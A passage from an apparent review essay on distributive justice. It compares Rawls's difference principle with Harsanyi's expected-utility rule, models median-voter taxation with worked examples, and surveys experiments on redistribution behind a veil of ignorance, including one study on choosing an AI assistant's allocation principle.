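The difference principle selects the high tax in every row. As $\eta$ rises without limit, the expected-utility rule approaches maximin, but no finite value makes the two agree in every case. At $\eta = 9$, an extra pound for someone on £12,000 counts about two million times as much as an extra pound for someone on £60,000. With any of the values in the British guidance, from 1.0 to 1.5, Harsanyi's chooser would choose the low tax in all four rows.

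Rawls suggests that reasonable people in the original position might be extremely averse to risk, since they are choosing their prospects for a whole life. The utilitarian weighting could then come so close to the difference principle that he would choose that principle because it is simpler. Harsanyi, in turn, accepts maximin as an approximation in studies of income tax, because it doesn't require the exact shape of people's utility functions. If such a study recommended a top marginal rate of 50%, he would infer that the right rate was no higher, and presumably a little lower. So the two men may be closer on taxes than on moral theory. The table gives some reason for caution, because the approximation fails when the poorer group gains very little and everyone else loses a lot.

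### Is maximin absurd?

Harsanyi thinks that maximin would ruin anyone who lived by it. In his example, someone in New York can choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago, but taking the Chicago job means flying, and the plane might crash. Maximin forbids the flight however small the risk, and it forbids crossing a street for the same reason.

This is a good objection to maximin as a general rule, but Rawls doesn't defend it as one. The traveller knows that crashes are rare and cares a great deal about having a better job, so two of the three conditions for using maximin fail. Harsanyi's more damaging point is that whenever maximin leads to a sensible choice, maximising expected utility leads to the same choice or nearly the same one. One of Rawls's own examples supports this. It has three options, each with three possible results in hundreds of dollars: (−7,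 8, 12), (−8, 7, 14) and (5, 6, 8). Maximin selects the last, where the worst result is a gain of $500. But if the three results are equally likely, the last option also has the highest average, about $633 against $433 for each of the others. Anyone maximising expected utility who was risk-averse or risk-neutral would therefore choose it too.

Harsanyi then objects to the difference principle with an example in which two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer with the drug. Harsanyi argues that the difference principle gives the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off, although it would do the other patient much more good. By Harsanyi's account, Rawls answered in 1974 that maximin is a principle for large-scale institutions and was never meant for a doctor's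 choice between patients. Harsanyi calls this defence "singularly inept" and replies that a whole country has to decide whether scarce doctors should go first to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill.

He is right that nothing in the example depends on its size. However, Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, also distinguishes maximin as a standard for distributing income from maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty, and says that his reasons for the first don't depend on the second. If so, the Chicago job example doesn't count against the first, and a critic needs an example about the distribution of income.

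Rawls himself admits that it seems extraordinary that the justice of giving the better-off another billion dollars should depend on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny. The last row of the table above is a milder example. He answers that such cases can't arise in practice, because he expects more people to become educated and large gaps in income to shrink when there are fair opportunities and a competitive economy.

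That is a claim about economics, and it could be false. Utilitarians defend themselves similarly when they say that slavery would never maximise happiness in actual societies. Rawls thinks the parties would be unwise to stake their liberties on such a calculation. His own principle also depends on facts, as he acknowledges, though in the penny case money is at stake rather than freedom.

### Could people keep the agreement?

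Rawls has other arguments that don't require maximin, including one about what he calls the strains of commitment. The parties in the original position are making a permanent agreement, and they can't make it in good faith unless they expect to honour it even if they end up among the losers. Rawls doubts that people could keep a promise to accept a loss of freedom for life so that others could have more.

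He also argues that a just society has to be stable, meaning that people who grow up under its rules come to support them. The difference principle gives the worst-off a reason to support the rules, because it allows only inequalities that benefit them. Under the utility principle, they might have to accept lower prospects for their whole lives because others gain more than they lose. Rawls thinks most people could do this only if they had unusually strong sympathy for others.

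Finally, the principles must be public. Rawls expects poorer members of society to find it harder to believe in their own worth if everyone knows that society may sacrifice their prospects for a larger total. A utilitarian can reply that lost self-respect lowers utility, so the calculation already includes it. Rawls answers that if average utility is highest when people publicly accept his principles, the parties should choose his principles, and calling the result utilitarian would be a mistake.

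Harsanyi thinks that justification is owed instead to everyone except the worst-off person. If the original position had really happened, they could complain that their ancestors gave that person's interests undue priority. He also doubts Rawls's account of stability because it describes citizens who always act from a sense of justice, which no society has sustained for long except during revolutions and popular wars.

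If £12,000 is not enough to live decently, the poorer group may be unable to accept the low tax, and Rawls's point about commitment is strong. If it is enough, it's hard to see why people could accept £12,001 but not £12,000. The commitment argument therefore supports a decent minimum more clearly than the highest possible minimum. The stability argument doesn't have this limit, because it concerns whether the worst-off benefit from inequality at all, but it relies on a prediction about how people will feel.

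### What do the utilities measure?

The economist Amartya Sen, and later John Weymark, questioned whether Harsanyi's theorems are about welfare. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's numbers represent how a person ranks gambles, but they need not measure how well off the person is.

Suppose we could measure welfare directly, and everyone is cautious enough to rank gambles by the average square root of welfare. One society gives two people welfare levels of 16 and 100, and another gives them 49 and 64. The first has the higher average welfare, 58 against 56.5. But Harsanyi's formula averages the square roots, which gives 7 for the first society and 7.5 for the second, so it ranks the second higher. The second might be a good choice, but utilitarians traditionally wanted the highest average welfare. The theorems are still mathematically valid, and the objection is to the name "utilitarian".

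Harsanyi had already answered a similar complaint from Rawls. If someone pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $1,000, Harsanyi infers that the prize is at least a thousand times as important to them as the $5. He reasons that people take bad odds because they badly want the prize and hardly miss the stake, so we can tell from their gambles how much things matter to them. This is plausible for many choices, but it assumes that nobody gambles for the thrill or avoids a bet out of anxiety. Dietrich (2022), in *Welfare vs. Utility*, argues that natural assumptions lead to a different measure of welfare, and that Harsanyi's aggregation theorem changes when we use it.

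Even with a perfect measure of welfare, there would be another objection, which is that people's attitudes to their own risks are not views about fairness between people. Suppose everyone in a society is indifferent to risk and cares only about average income, so that $\eta = 0$. The expected-utility rule then ranks a society where half the people have £0 and half have £80,000 above one where everybody has £39,000. Each person might accept that gamble for themselves. But a person born into the poorer group never had a gambler's chance of getting the higher income, and the richer group's gains don't compensate them.

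Harsanyi would say the rule is fair because it gives everyone's interests equal weight. Rawls replies that principles of justice shouldn't depend on special attitudes to risk, so his veil hides them. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because he still has to claim that his principles are rational for anyone whose aversion to uncertainty is within a normal range.

Rawls also doubts that the equal-chance calculation makes sense. A person weighing up their own possible futures compares them by their own aims. Harsanyi's chooser has to average the satisfactions of many people, each judged by that person's aims, and so has no aims of their own. Rawls calls such choosers "bare-persons". His own parties know that they have some fundamental aims and want to protect them, without knowing what those aims are. Harsanyi answers by appealing to shared psychological laws, but this shows at most how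 to compare satisfactions, not why someone with aims of their own should be willing to exchange those aims for anybody else's.

### Justice and actual agreement

Buchanan, Tullock and Rawls all look to lasting rules rather than to the next vote, and Eusepi (2006), in *Public finance and welfare*, treats them as the founders of a single alternative to the present welfare state, one in which a constitution would govern redistribution. But in Buchanan and Tullock's account, the people choosing the rules want income insurance and keep their own tastes and attitudes to risk, whereas Harsanyi and Rawls tell people to set aside whatever they know about themselves.

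This affects what could prove each argument wrong. If surveys showed that most people can predict quite accurately how a constitutional tax rule would affect them, that would weaken Buchanan and Tullock's explanation of why people might agree on one. It would not weaken Harsanyi's argument, because he acknowledges that people often know their position when they express a preference. Rawls's argument would also be unaffected, because he holds that anyone can enter the original position at any time by reasoning under its restrictions.

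Rawls imagines a slaveholder who tells his slaves that slavery maximises average happiness in their society, and that he would have chosen the average principle in the original position even at the risk of being a slave. Rawls accepts that the slaves can't reply that no such choice took place, because his own contract never took place either. They have to show that people in the original position would reject the principle.

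If people actually consented to a lasting tax rule, it would have some authority even over those who later lost by it. The difference principle and the expected-utility rule, by contrast, are only as convincing as their assumptions, and reasonable people dispute these, particularly Harsanyi's equal probabilities and Rawls's extreme priority for the worst-off. A legislature persuaded by either argument could adopt its rule, but it couldn't claim that the citizens had already agreed to it.

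## Does a majority redistribute more than people would have chosen in advance?

Buchanan and Tullock expected a majority to redistribute more than the same people would have chosen before they knew their incomes. If voters can set only the rate of a linear tax that funds an equal grant to everyone, whether this is true varies between societies. It depends mostly on how much people dislike risk and how far the median income is below the average.

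The usual model of such a vote goes back to the economists Thomas Romer (1975) and Kevin Roberts (1977). The best-known version is by Meltzer and Richard (1981), in *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government*. In their model, people differ in how much they can produce in an hour, and each chooses how much to work. Voters care only about their own consumption and free time, and they know that people will earn less if the tax rises. Meltzer and Richard point out that without this effect, nothing would stop a majority with below-average incomes from making all incomes equal.

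### What rate does a voter want?

Suppose a voter earns $y$, the average income is $m$ and the tax rate is $t$. If the rate goes up by one percentage point, the voter pays an extra 1% of $y$. The grant also rises, but by less than 1% of $m$, because people earn less when they keep less. The elasticity of income, $e$, measures this response: it is the percentage rise in reported income when the share people keep after tax rises by one percent. The grant is $tm$, and as the rate goes up, the grant grows by

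$$m\left(1 - e\,\frac{t}{1-t}\right)$$

per unit of tax. The voter wants a higher rate as long as this is more than $y$. At the voter's preferred rate the two are equal, which we can rearrange as

$$\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{1 - y/m}{e}.$$

The voter will also work slightly less when the tax rises, but this doesn't need a separate term. People who have already chosen the hours that suit them best are almost indifferent to working a few minutes more or less. (Meltzer and Richard don't assume a constant elasticity, so their own condition is more general than this one.)

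Take five people who would earn £10,000, £20,000, £30,000, £50,000 and £90,000 if there were no tax. The average is £40,000 and the median is £30,000. Let $e$ be 0.25 for everyone, which is near the middle of the usual estimates for whole economies. All five incomes then fall in the same proportion when the tax rises, so $y/m$ stays the same. For the median voter, $1 - y/m$ is $1 - 30/40 = 0.25$. Dividing this by $e$ gives 1, so the median voter's preferred rate is 50%.

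We can check this in pounds. At a tax rate of 30%, the median voter earns about £27,400, so another percentage point would cost them £274 and raise their grant by £327. At 50%, the cost and the gain are both £252. At 60%, another point would cost them £239 and raise their grant by only £199.

At that rate the median voter has about £29,400 to spend, slightly less than the £30,000 they would have with no tax. They still prefer the tax because they work about 16% less. The person on £10,000 would like a rate of 75%, and the person on £20,000 a rate of 67%. The two people with above-average incomes want no tax.

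### Why the median voter decides

If the five people vote between 50% and 40%, the three poorest prefer 50%, so it wins. If they vote between 50% and 60%, the three richest prefer 50%, so it wins again. The 50% rate beats any other rate too, because everyone on one side of the median agrees with the median voter. But almost nobody gets their favourite rate, and Meltzer and Richard suggest that this is why the size of government can stay the same while most citizens complain about it.

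This result requires richer people to want lower taxes than poorer people do. Roberts showed that they will if changing the tax never changes the order of people's incomes. Meltzer and Richard then showed that incomes stay in order if people choose to consume more when given more money, which is a mild assumption.

Other assumptions are stronger. *Testing Theories of Redistribution* (Huber, Machtei and Stephens, 2023) lists several, including that everybody votes and that no other issue matters. Voters must also know their incomes and expect them to stay much the same, since someone who hopes to be rich next year may not want a high tax now.

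The tax rate in this model depends heavily on who can vote. If only the three richest people in the example could vote, the person on £50,000 would be the median voter and there would be no tax. Giving the other two the vote would raise the rate to 50%. Meltzer and Richard think that extending the vote to poorer people helps explain why governments grew in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries.

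### The same formula for someone choosing in advance

Now suppose the five people choose a lasting rate at the constitutional level, when each has an equal chance of ending up with any of the five incomes. A small tax rise would help them if they turned out poor and hurt them if they turned out rich. To decide whether it is worthwhile, they have to weigh each possible gain or loss by how much an extra pound would matter to them at that income.

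Let $g_i$ be the welfare weight on the person with income $y_i$. Everyone's grant goes up by the same amount, while person $i$ pays more tax in proportion to $y_i$. At the best rate, the weighted gains and losses add up to zero, so

$$\sum_i g_i\left[m\left(1 - e\,\frac{t}{1-t}\right) - y_i\right] = 0.$$

Dividing by the sum of the weights gives

$$\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{1 - \hat{y}/m}{e}, \qquad \hat{y} = \frac{\sum_i g_i y_i}{\sum_i g_i}.$$

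This is the median voter's formula with $y$ replaced by $\hat{y}$, the welfare-weighted average income. The median voter's choice is the special case in which the median person has all the weight. If people choose as Harsanyi proposed, with an equal chance of being anyone, the weights depend on $\eta$, the measure of risk aversion used earlier. The difference principle, applied to income alone, puts all the weight on the poorest person.

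With $\eta = 1$, each weight is $1/c$, where $c$ is income after tax and grant. Since $c$ depends on the tax, we need a rate that is consistent with the weights it produces. A rate of 47% meets this condition. It leaves the five people with about £20,600, £25,100, £29,600, £38,700 and £56,700, so an extra pound counts almost three times as much for the poorest as for the richest. Averaging the five original incomes with these weights gives about £31,200, and putting that average into the formula gives 47% again.

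| Who chooses the rate | Income used in the formula | Tax rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advance chooser, risk-neutral ($\eta = 0$) | £40,000 | 0% |
| Advance chooser, square-root utility ($\eta = 0.5$) | £34,400 | 36% |
| Advance chooser, weights $1/c$ ($\eta = 1$) | £31,200 | 47% |
| Median voter | £30,000 | 50% |
| Advance chooser, weights $1/c^2$ ($\eta = 2$) | £27,000 | 57% |
| Only the poorest person counts | £10,000 | 75% |

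The weights in the table depend only on how much people have to spend. They don't account for the greater effort that higher earners make in this example. If we subtract the cost of each person's effort before calculating the weights, the rates for $\eta = 1$ and $\eta = 2$ both fall by almost two percentage points. Using the same elasticity for everyone is also a simplification, because some people can change their hours or hide their income much more easily than others.

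### When does the majority go too far?

In this example, the majority redistributes too much, as Buchanan and Tullock claimed, if $\eta$ is below about 1.24, and too little if $\eta$ is higher. Someone with the square-root utility that Niskanen used would have chosen 36% in advance and would regard the majority's 50% as far too much. The three values in the British guidance, 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5, give advance rates of 47%, 51% and 53%. These rates are all fairly close to 50% but fall on both sides of it, so the answer changes within the range that the government considers reasonable.

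This closeness is partly an accident of the five incomes. The next table changes them but keeps the average at £40,000:

| Incomes with no tax (£ thousand) | Median voter | Advance chooser, $\eta = 1$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10, 20, 40, 50, 80 | 0% | 44% |
| 10, 20, 30, 50, 90 | 50% | 47% |
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 120 | 67% | 53% |

In the first society, the median voter has the average income, so at any tax rate the grant would only return what they had paid, and the tax would discourage them from doing worthwhile work. They vote for no tax, even though two of the five people are quite poor. A risk-averse person choosing in advance would still want a tax as insurance, because they might turn out to be one of those two. In the last society, four equally poor people can tax a single rich one. This majority redistributes more than someone choosing in advance would, because that person would have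 a one in five chance of being the rich one.

When people vote after incomes are known, the tax rate they choose therefore depends on how the median income compares with the average, and not on how the other incomes are spread out. If the poorest person became much poorer and the richest gained the same amount, the median voter would want the same rate.

The elasticity can change the answer too, even though it enters both formulas in the same way. With the original five incomes and $\eta = 1$, an elasticity of 0.1 leads the median voter to choose 71% and the advance chooser 62%. At 0.5, the median voter chooses 33% and the advance chooser 35%. When taxes do more damage, both want a lower rate. But a lower rate leaves the poor further behind, which gives them more weight in the advance chooser's calculation and not in the median voter's.

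Hsu and Yang (2008), in *Political Economy and the Social Marginal Cost of Public Funds*, make this comparison with American data. They assume that existing US policy is what the median voter wants, then ask whether people with Harsanyi's equal chances would have wanted more or less redistribution. Both formulas contain the same elasticity, so they only need to compare the median income with the weighted average income under existing policy. In 1990 the median was 80.1% of the mean and the weighted average was 77.4%, so the median voter was slightly too rich to want as much redistribution as someone choosing in advance. They find the same for 1976, 1981 and 1986, and conclude that redistribution was inadequate in all four years.

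The welfare weights come from an earlier study that estimated how people's quality of life varies with income. In 1990, these weights made an extra dollar worth about 2.8 times as much to the poorest fifth of households as to the richest fifth, although the richest fifth had 12 times the income. Weights that fell more steeply with income would have strengthened the conclusion.

But the margin is small, and Hsu and Yang calculate the weights from incomes before tax. If the same curve applied to income after tax and transfers, a linear tax of 30% would raise the 1990 figure from 77.4% to about 82%, and the majority would appear to redistribute slightly too much. The result is better evidence that the two choices were close than that the majority redistributed too little. It also doesn't measure how much the US government actually redistributed, because Hsu and Yang assume that the median voter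 got the policy they wanted.

### A majority that can choose who pays

The majority that worried Buchanan and Tullock could also choose who paid and who received. A median voter who can only set a linear tax has to pay it too, and share the proceeds with people outside the majority. With the 50% tax in the example, the three people below the average together receive about £25,200 more than they pay, but only a sixth of this goes to the median voter, while half goes to the poorest person.

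If we remove the restriction, there may be no stable result. Suppose the five people have £200,000 between them and can divide it however a majority likes. The three poorest could take everything and have £66,667 each. The two richest could then offer one of the three £80,000 and keep £60,000 each. After that, the two people left with nothing could offer £70,000 to one of the two richest and take £65,000 each. Every division can lose a vote to another one. Bellani and Ursprung (2016) explain in their survey of this literature, *The Political Economy of Redistribution Policy*, that the linear tax avoids the problem by leaving voters with only one number to choose.

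They also note that restrictions of this kind are often constitutional provisions, which voters can't change through ordinary politics. The 50% tax therefore results from both the vote and an earlier decision that everyone would pay the same rate and receive the same grant.

Letting people vote on just a few separate tax rates can be enough to undo the result. Dolmas (2008), in *What Do Majority-Voting Politics Say About Redistributive Taxation of Consumption*, studied a model economy where people vote on tax rates for wages, income from capital, and consumption. Of the many combinations of rates he tried, none could beat all the others. He then took each of 20 rich countries' average tax rates in the 1990s and had his model voters choose between them. He could arrange ten of these, including the American, Norwegian and Austrian ones, in a cycle where each loses to the next. We therefore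 can't predict from majority rule alone whether a country will tax like the United States or like Norway.

A majority with more freedom might also ignore the poor. Bellani and Ursprung describe a model in which the rich win over people just below the average by topping up their incomes. In the five-person example, this would cost the two richest people £10,000, which they could raise with a tax of about 17% on their earnings above £40,000. The median voter would then have £40,000, and the two richest would have £48,300 and £81,700. All three would be better off than with the 50% linear tax, even counting the extra free time the linear tax gives them. The two poorest would get nothing. A very risk-averse person choosing in advance would consider this far too little redistribution, even though the majority is using its power to tax just as Buchanan and Tullock feared.

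Some evidence suggests that the middle does have this kind of influence. The economist George Stigler used the name "Director's law" for the claim that public services benefit the middle class most, while the rich and the poor pay much of the cost. Bellani and Ursprung also report a study of the Netherlands in which Floris Zoutman and colleagues (2016) worked out the welfare weights implied by each political party's tax plans. Every party put more weight on the poor than on the rich, but the most weight on the middle. Harsanyi's rule would instead put the most weight on the poorest, because an extra pound is worth most to them.

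Even with a single tax rate, a majority may redistribute too much if current policy affects who later votes for redistribution. Dolmas describes a model by John Hassler and colleagues in which redistribution discourages young people from making investments that could raise their later incomes, so more of them end up poor and vote for more redistribution. In that model, voters redistribute more, and for longer, than a planner who could commit to a policy in advance. The five-person example leaves out this effect because its people can change how hard they work but not how productive they are.

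### Do countries follow the median voter?

If the model is right, countries where the average income is further above the median should redistribute more. Most tests have not supported this prediction.

Huber and colleagues used 504 annual observations of rich countries from 1969 to 2019. They measured redistribution as the percentage by which taxes and transfers reduce the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. They left out households with elderly members, because people who rely on a generous state pension have little other income and make inequality before transfers look very high. Countries with a higher ratio of mean to median income tended to redistribute less, and the effect was highly significant.

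*Goodbye to Meltzer-Richard* (2025), in the *Journal of European Social Policy*, reports the same negative effect in 589 observations from 1963 to 2019. Its design and wording are so similar to the earlier study's that it is probably a later version rather than a second independent test. However, the working paper *Income Inequality, Redistribution and Poverty* also found no support for the prediction, using 110 observations from the Luxembourg Income Study, an international database of household incomes. It found that voters' expressed preferences are a better guide to how much a country redistributes.

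Huber and colleagues favour a different explanation, in which unequal incomes go together with unequal political power unless strong unions and left-wing parties counteract it. In their data, left-wing governments redistributed more. The correlation between inequality and less generous governments can't prove that one causes the other, since both may depend on how well organised workers are. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the median voter gets what they want.

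Some earlier, more favourable results support only part of the model. According to Bellani and Ursprung, Branko Milanovic found in 2000 that countries with more unequal market incomes redistribute more to the poor. But once he left out pensions, the middle class gained little, even though the model gives the middle voter the deciding vote. Francesco Scervini extended this work in 2012 to 24 countries between 1967 and 2006. He also found that redistribution rises with inequality, but not the significant difference between democracies and other countries that we would expect if voting were the cause.

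A positive correlation between inequality and redistribution can also arise without anybody voting differently. When unemployment rises, market incomes become more unequal and the government automatically pays out more in benefits. Huber and colleagues therefore control for unemployment. Claveria and Sorić (2023), in *Inequality and redistribution*, found a mostly positive relationship in Scandinavian and Mediterranean countries between 1980 and 2021, though its strength changed over time. They measured inequality by the income share of the top 1% and by the share of the top tenth relative to the bottom half. In the model, a change in either measure affects the median voter's choice only if the gap between mean and median income also changes.

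The best recent evidence that middle-income people have power over redistribution comes from the United States. In *The Effect of Inequality on Redistribution*, Boskin, Elnahal and Zhang (2024) used 25 years of data on state and federal taxes and transfers. To separate cause from effect, they looked at changes in market income caused by outside shocks, such as those to international trade and commodity prices. When one fifth of the population lost market income to another, taxes and transfers made up more of the loss for the middle fifth than for any other. The model predicts something like this, because the median voter will want a higher tax after their own income falls.

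Boskin and colleagues also found that the middle fifth tended to benefit when income moved between other groups, and they refer to a "greedy median voter". The linear model can't explain this, because moving income from the poorest fifth to the richest changes neither the mean nor the median, and so shouldn't change the tax. The result fits better with a majority that can direct benefits towards the middle.

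### Who has the deciding vote?

The model might fail because the voter who decides the outcome is richer than the person with the median income. Eguia and Xefteris (2022), in *Lognormal (Re)Distribution*, start from the fact that richer Americans are more likely to vote. In 2018, turnout was about 35% among people with family incomes below $10,000 and 72% among those with $150,000 or more. They estimate that the median person who voted had a family income of $87,000, higher than that of 59% of the population.

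Eguia and Xefteris then fitted their own model of elections to US incomes and transfers. Existing policy is what this voter would want only if giving a poor person one more dollar reduces the country's total income by about $1.32. If the loss is closer to 73 cents, as some estimates suggest, the policy would suit someone richer still, at about the 64th percentile. They calculate that halving the gap in turnout would raise means-tested transfers from 5.2% to 8.3% of the economy if the $1.32 figure is correct. These results depend on their assumption that the distribution of incomes keeps the same general shape after taxes and transfers, but the low turnout of poorer people doesn't depend on any model.

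People may also misjudge their place in the income distribution. Bellani and Ursprung describe a survey of 1,100 households in Greater Buenos Aires in which Guillermo Cruces and colleagues found systematic errors in people's estimates of their rank. When people who had placed themselves too high learned their true position, they tended to ask for more redistribution. If most voters overestimated their rank in this way, the majority would choose a lower tax than the formula predicts.

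A vote on a linear tax is less likely to redistribute too much if the deciding voter is richer than the median, or thinks they are. When incomes become more unequal, a risk-averse person choosing in advance generally wants more redistribution. If rich democracies with more inequality actually redistribute less, as Huber and colleagues' finding suggests, they are probably the least likely to redistribute too much, unless their citizens also mind risk less or respond more strongly to taxes.

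## Do people choose differently when they do not know their own position?

In experiments, people who don't know whether they will be rich or poor tend to choose more moderate redistribution than people who do know. Whether they choose more redistribution on average than the informed group depends on how many people in that group would gain from it. Support for Rawls's difference principle has ranged from nobody to a large majority, partly because experimenters offered people different alternatives.

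### Groups that had to agree

In *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) argue that Harsanyi and Rawls reached opposite conclusions from similar thought experiments because each worked alone. One person may not foresee how people with different lives would trade one value against another in a discussion. Frohlich and Oppenheimer therefore had groups discuss principles of justice in a laboratory before anyone knew what income they would receive. A group could adopt a principle only if all its members agreed, and the choice affected their pay.

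The groups did agree, and they overwhelmingly chose to guarantee everyone a minimum income and then make the average income as high as possible. *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?* (Hörisch, 2008) reports that no group in the original experiments, which Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Cheryl Eavey published in 1987, chose to make the lowest income as high as possible.

An invented example shows how the rules differ. Suppose a society has three groups of equal size and a choice of three taxes:

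| | Poorest third | Middle third | Richest third | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low tax | £12,000 | £30,000 | £60,000 | £34,000 |
| Medium tax | £15,000 | £28,000 | £50,000 | £31,000 |
| High tax | £17,000 | £22,000 | £30,000 | £23,000 |

Maximising the average selects the low tax, and the difference principle selects the high tax. The groups' favourite rule selects the medium tax if the guaranteed minimum is £15,000, but the low tax if it is £12,000 and the high tax if it is £17,000. People who agree on that rule may therefore still disagree about which tax to choose until they agree on the minimum.

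The result is worse for Rawls's prediction than for Harsanyi's, because the expected-utility rule doesn't always select the highest average income. In the table, it selects the low tax at $\eta = 1$ but the medium tax at $\eta = 1.3$ or $1.5$. A group of moderately risk-averse people might therefore choose a guaranteed minimum as a simple rule close to what Harsanyi recommended. In his 1995 introduction to the paperback edition of *Political Liberalism*, Rawls came to accept a similar rule, improving general well-being while guaranteeing everyone enough, as a reasonable conception of justice, though he still thought his own was the most reasonable.

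### Setting a tax before and after learning one's income

People who want to protect the poor might be insuring themselves or might care about others, and group discussions don't show which. Durante, Putterman and van der Weele (2013), in *Preferences for Redistribution and Perception of Fairness*, tried to separate these motives by asking 336 Brown University students, in groups of 21, to set a linear tax with an equal grant. The students' possible earnings ranged from $0.11 to $100, with an average of $19.80, and were proportional to actual American incomes before tax. Instead of voting, each student chose a tax rate, knowing that the experimenters might pick it at random and apply it to the group.

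The students first chose taxes as outsiders, who would receive about $20 whatever happened to the others' earnings. They then chose as members of the group, without knowing their rank. In seven of the sixteen sessions, 147 students then learned their rank and could choose again. Each time, they set separate taxes for four ways of deciding who earned what: a random draw, the average income of the area their family came from, a general knowledge quiz, and the computer game Tetris.

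The random draw gives the cleanest comparison, because nobody has any reason to expect a high or low rank:

| Earnings decided by a random draw | Average tax | Chose 0% | Chose 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outsider | 49% | 20% | 19% |
| Member who doesn't know their rank | 55% | 13% | 22% |
| Member who knows their rank | 53% | 35% | 41% |

Learning their rank hardly changed the average tax rate students chose, but it pushed more of them to the extremes. About a third chose a tax of 0% or 100% before they knew their rank, and more than three quarters did so afterwards. The median choice was 50% in all three rows, although in the last row one more student above 50% would have raised it to 60%. If these students had voted, a majority would probably have settled on roughly the rate the typical student wanted in advance. This comparison does not support Buchanan and Tullock's fear of excessive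 redistribution.

Once people knew their rank, self-interest was by far the strongest motive. Across all four methods combined, students in the top ten places chose an average tax of about 21%, while the rest chose 83%. But almost a third of the students who would have earned most with no tax still chose to have one, so self-interest wasn't the only motive.

Outsiders had nothing to gain from the tax, so their choices show concern for others. In most sessions, Durante and colleagues charged them up to $1 for every ten percentage points they added to the tax. Outsiders in those sessions still chose some redistribution three quarters of the time and gave up $2.25 on average, just over a tenth of their expected pay. They also cared about where the inequality came from, choosing an average tax of 49% when earnings were random but 37% when the quiz decided them. They chose lower taxes when redistribution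 wasted a quarter of the revenue.

Insurance explains the small rise, about five percentage points, from the first row to the second, but the students may also have changed their answers because they had already answered a similar question. Durante and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out effects of question order, which was the same in every session.

From all the choices, they estimate that the average student put 81% of the weight on their own expected income, 15% on making that income less risky, 3% on the income of the poorest person and 1% on total income. When luck or family background decided earnings, the weight on the poorest person rose to 10%. The students disagreed a good deal. Women and more liberal students, for example, chose higher taxes as outsiders.

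When earnings depended instead on the quiz, on Tetris or on family background, the students chose an average tax of about 41% before they knew their rank, and those who could choose again once they knew it chose about 53%. Buchanan and Tullock would have predicted this increase, but the cause seems to be overconfidence. Half of the students' guesses about their rank were too optimistic, while fewer than a third were too pessimistic. People who expect to do well don't want much insurance, and many of these students later found out that they needed it. When Durante and colleagues took account of the ranks that students expected and then received, the gap shrank by two thirds and was no longer statistically significant.

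### Does the veil do more than create risk?

Someone who doesn't know their position faces a gamble and also has to decide what happens to other people without being able to favour themselves. Hörisch designed an experiment to separate these two parts of the choice, with 167 students at the University of Mannheim who earned about €16 each. In the basic game, a rich player has 12 units of money and a poor player has none. The rich player can transfer units to the poor player, but half of what they transfer is lost. To make the two players equal, the rich one has to give up eight units, which leaves each with four.

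In one version, students knew that they were the rich player. In the veil version, they chose the transfer first and then had an equal chance of being either player. The third version had the same gamble, but nobody filled the other place, and the money for it was not paid out. A student who cared only about their own earnings should make the same choice in the last two versions. Hörisch found these average transfers:

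| | Men | Women | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student knows they are the rich player | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Student doesn't know which player they are | 2.8 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Same gamble with no other player | 2.7 | 3.7 | 3.1 |

Most of the increase behind the veil also appears when there is nobody else to help, so insurance accounts for most of it, and seems to account for all of it among men. Women transferred 1.3 units more when another person's earnings were at stake, a statistically significant difference, though only 40 women played the veil version. Hörisch also compared each student's choices in the last two versions and found that 35% transferred more when there was another player, 21% transferred less and 44% transferred the same amount. The journal version, *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?* (Schildberg-Hörisch, 2010), concludes that many people behind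 the veil want equality for impartial reasons as well as for insurance.

Only 14% of the students behind the veil chose the equal split, which the difference principle requires here. Twice as many transferred nothing, which gives the highest total. When students faced the gamble alone, only 4% chose the equal split. Some people therefore made the worst-off player as well off as possible without being extremely risk-averse. This weakens the usual objection that only someone with unlimited risk aversion could want Rawls's rule.

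The gap between the first two rows of the table exaggerates the effect a veil would have in a democracy, because only rich players got to choose once they knew their position. If the poor players had chosen too, many would presumably have asked for a large transfer, and the average might have been higher than behind the veil. In Durante and colleagues' experiment, where people of every rank chose, the veil made almost no difference to the average when earnings were random. Anke Gerber and colleagues (2019) varied how much people knew about their own productivity and found more demand for redistribution when people had partial or no information than when they had full information. People don't seem to consistently want more redistribution, or consistently want less, before they know their incomes.

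Support for the difference principle also varies widely. Hörisch lists two experiments from the early 2000s in which 19% and 20% of people made choices that fitted it, and a 1993 experiment by Mitchell and colleagues in which between 65% and 83% did. Mitchell's participants had to take part and were not paid according to their choices. In a 1979 experiment by Curtis, people divided $3 between the better and the worse performer in a test of motor skill. The share who made the choice that maximin recommends was 13% when they knew which performer they were and 52% when they didn't. Being egalitarian costs nothing in an unpaid experiment and little when there is only $3 to divide, but these experiments differ in so many other ways that we can't attribute the whole range to money.

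### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, applied the method to AI in five online studies with 2,508 people. Each participant harvested trees in one of four fields, some with far more trees than others, and earned a bonus for each tree. An AI assistant could harvest extra trees for some players. Participants chose the assistant's principle, either helping the players who were most disadvantaged at the start or collecting as many trees as possible, which meant helping the players with the best fields. Some participants knew their field when they chose, and the others found out afterwards.

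In two large preregistered studies with about 890 people each, the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high behind the veil as among informed people. If half of the informed people had chosen that principle, about 72% and 69% of people behind the veil would have done so. Two smaller studies found larger effects, but with wide margins of error. The other players were computer programs in all of these studies, but participants thought they were human in all except one of the smaller studies, where they were told the truth. In that study, people behind the veil were still more likely to help the disadvantaged, even though no other human would benefit.

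After the harvest, Weidinger and colleagues also gave each participant a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. Some people's original principle had helped them in the old field but would not help them in the new one. In one of the large studies, 66% of the people in this group who had chosen to help the disadvantaged from behind the veil kept that principle, compared with 30% of those who had chosen it knowing their field. Most of those who had chosen to maximise the total abandoned that principle, whether they had chosen it from behind the veil (29% kept it) or knowing their field (33%).

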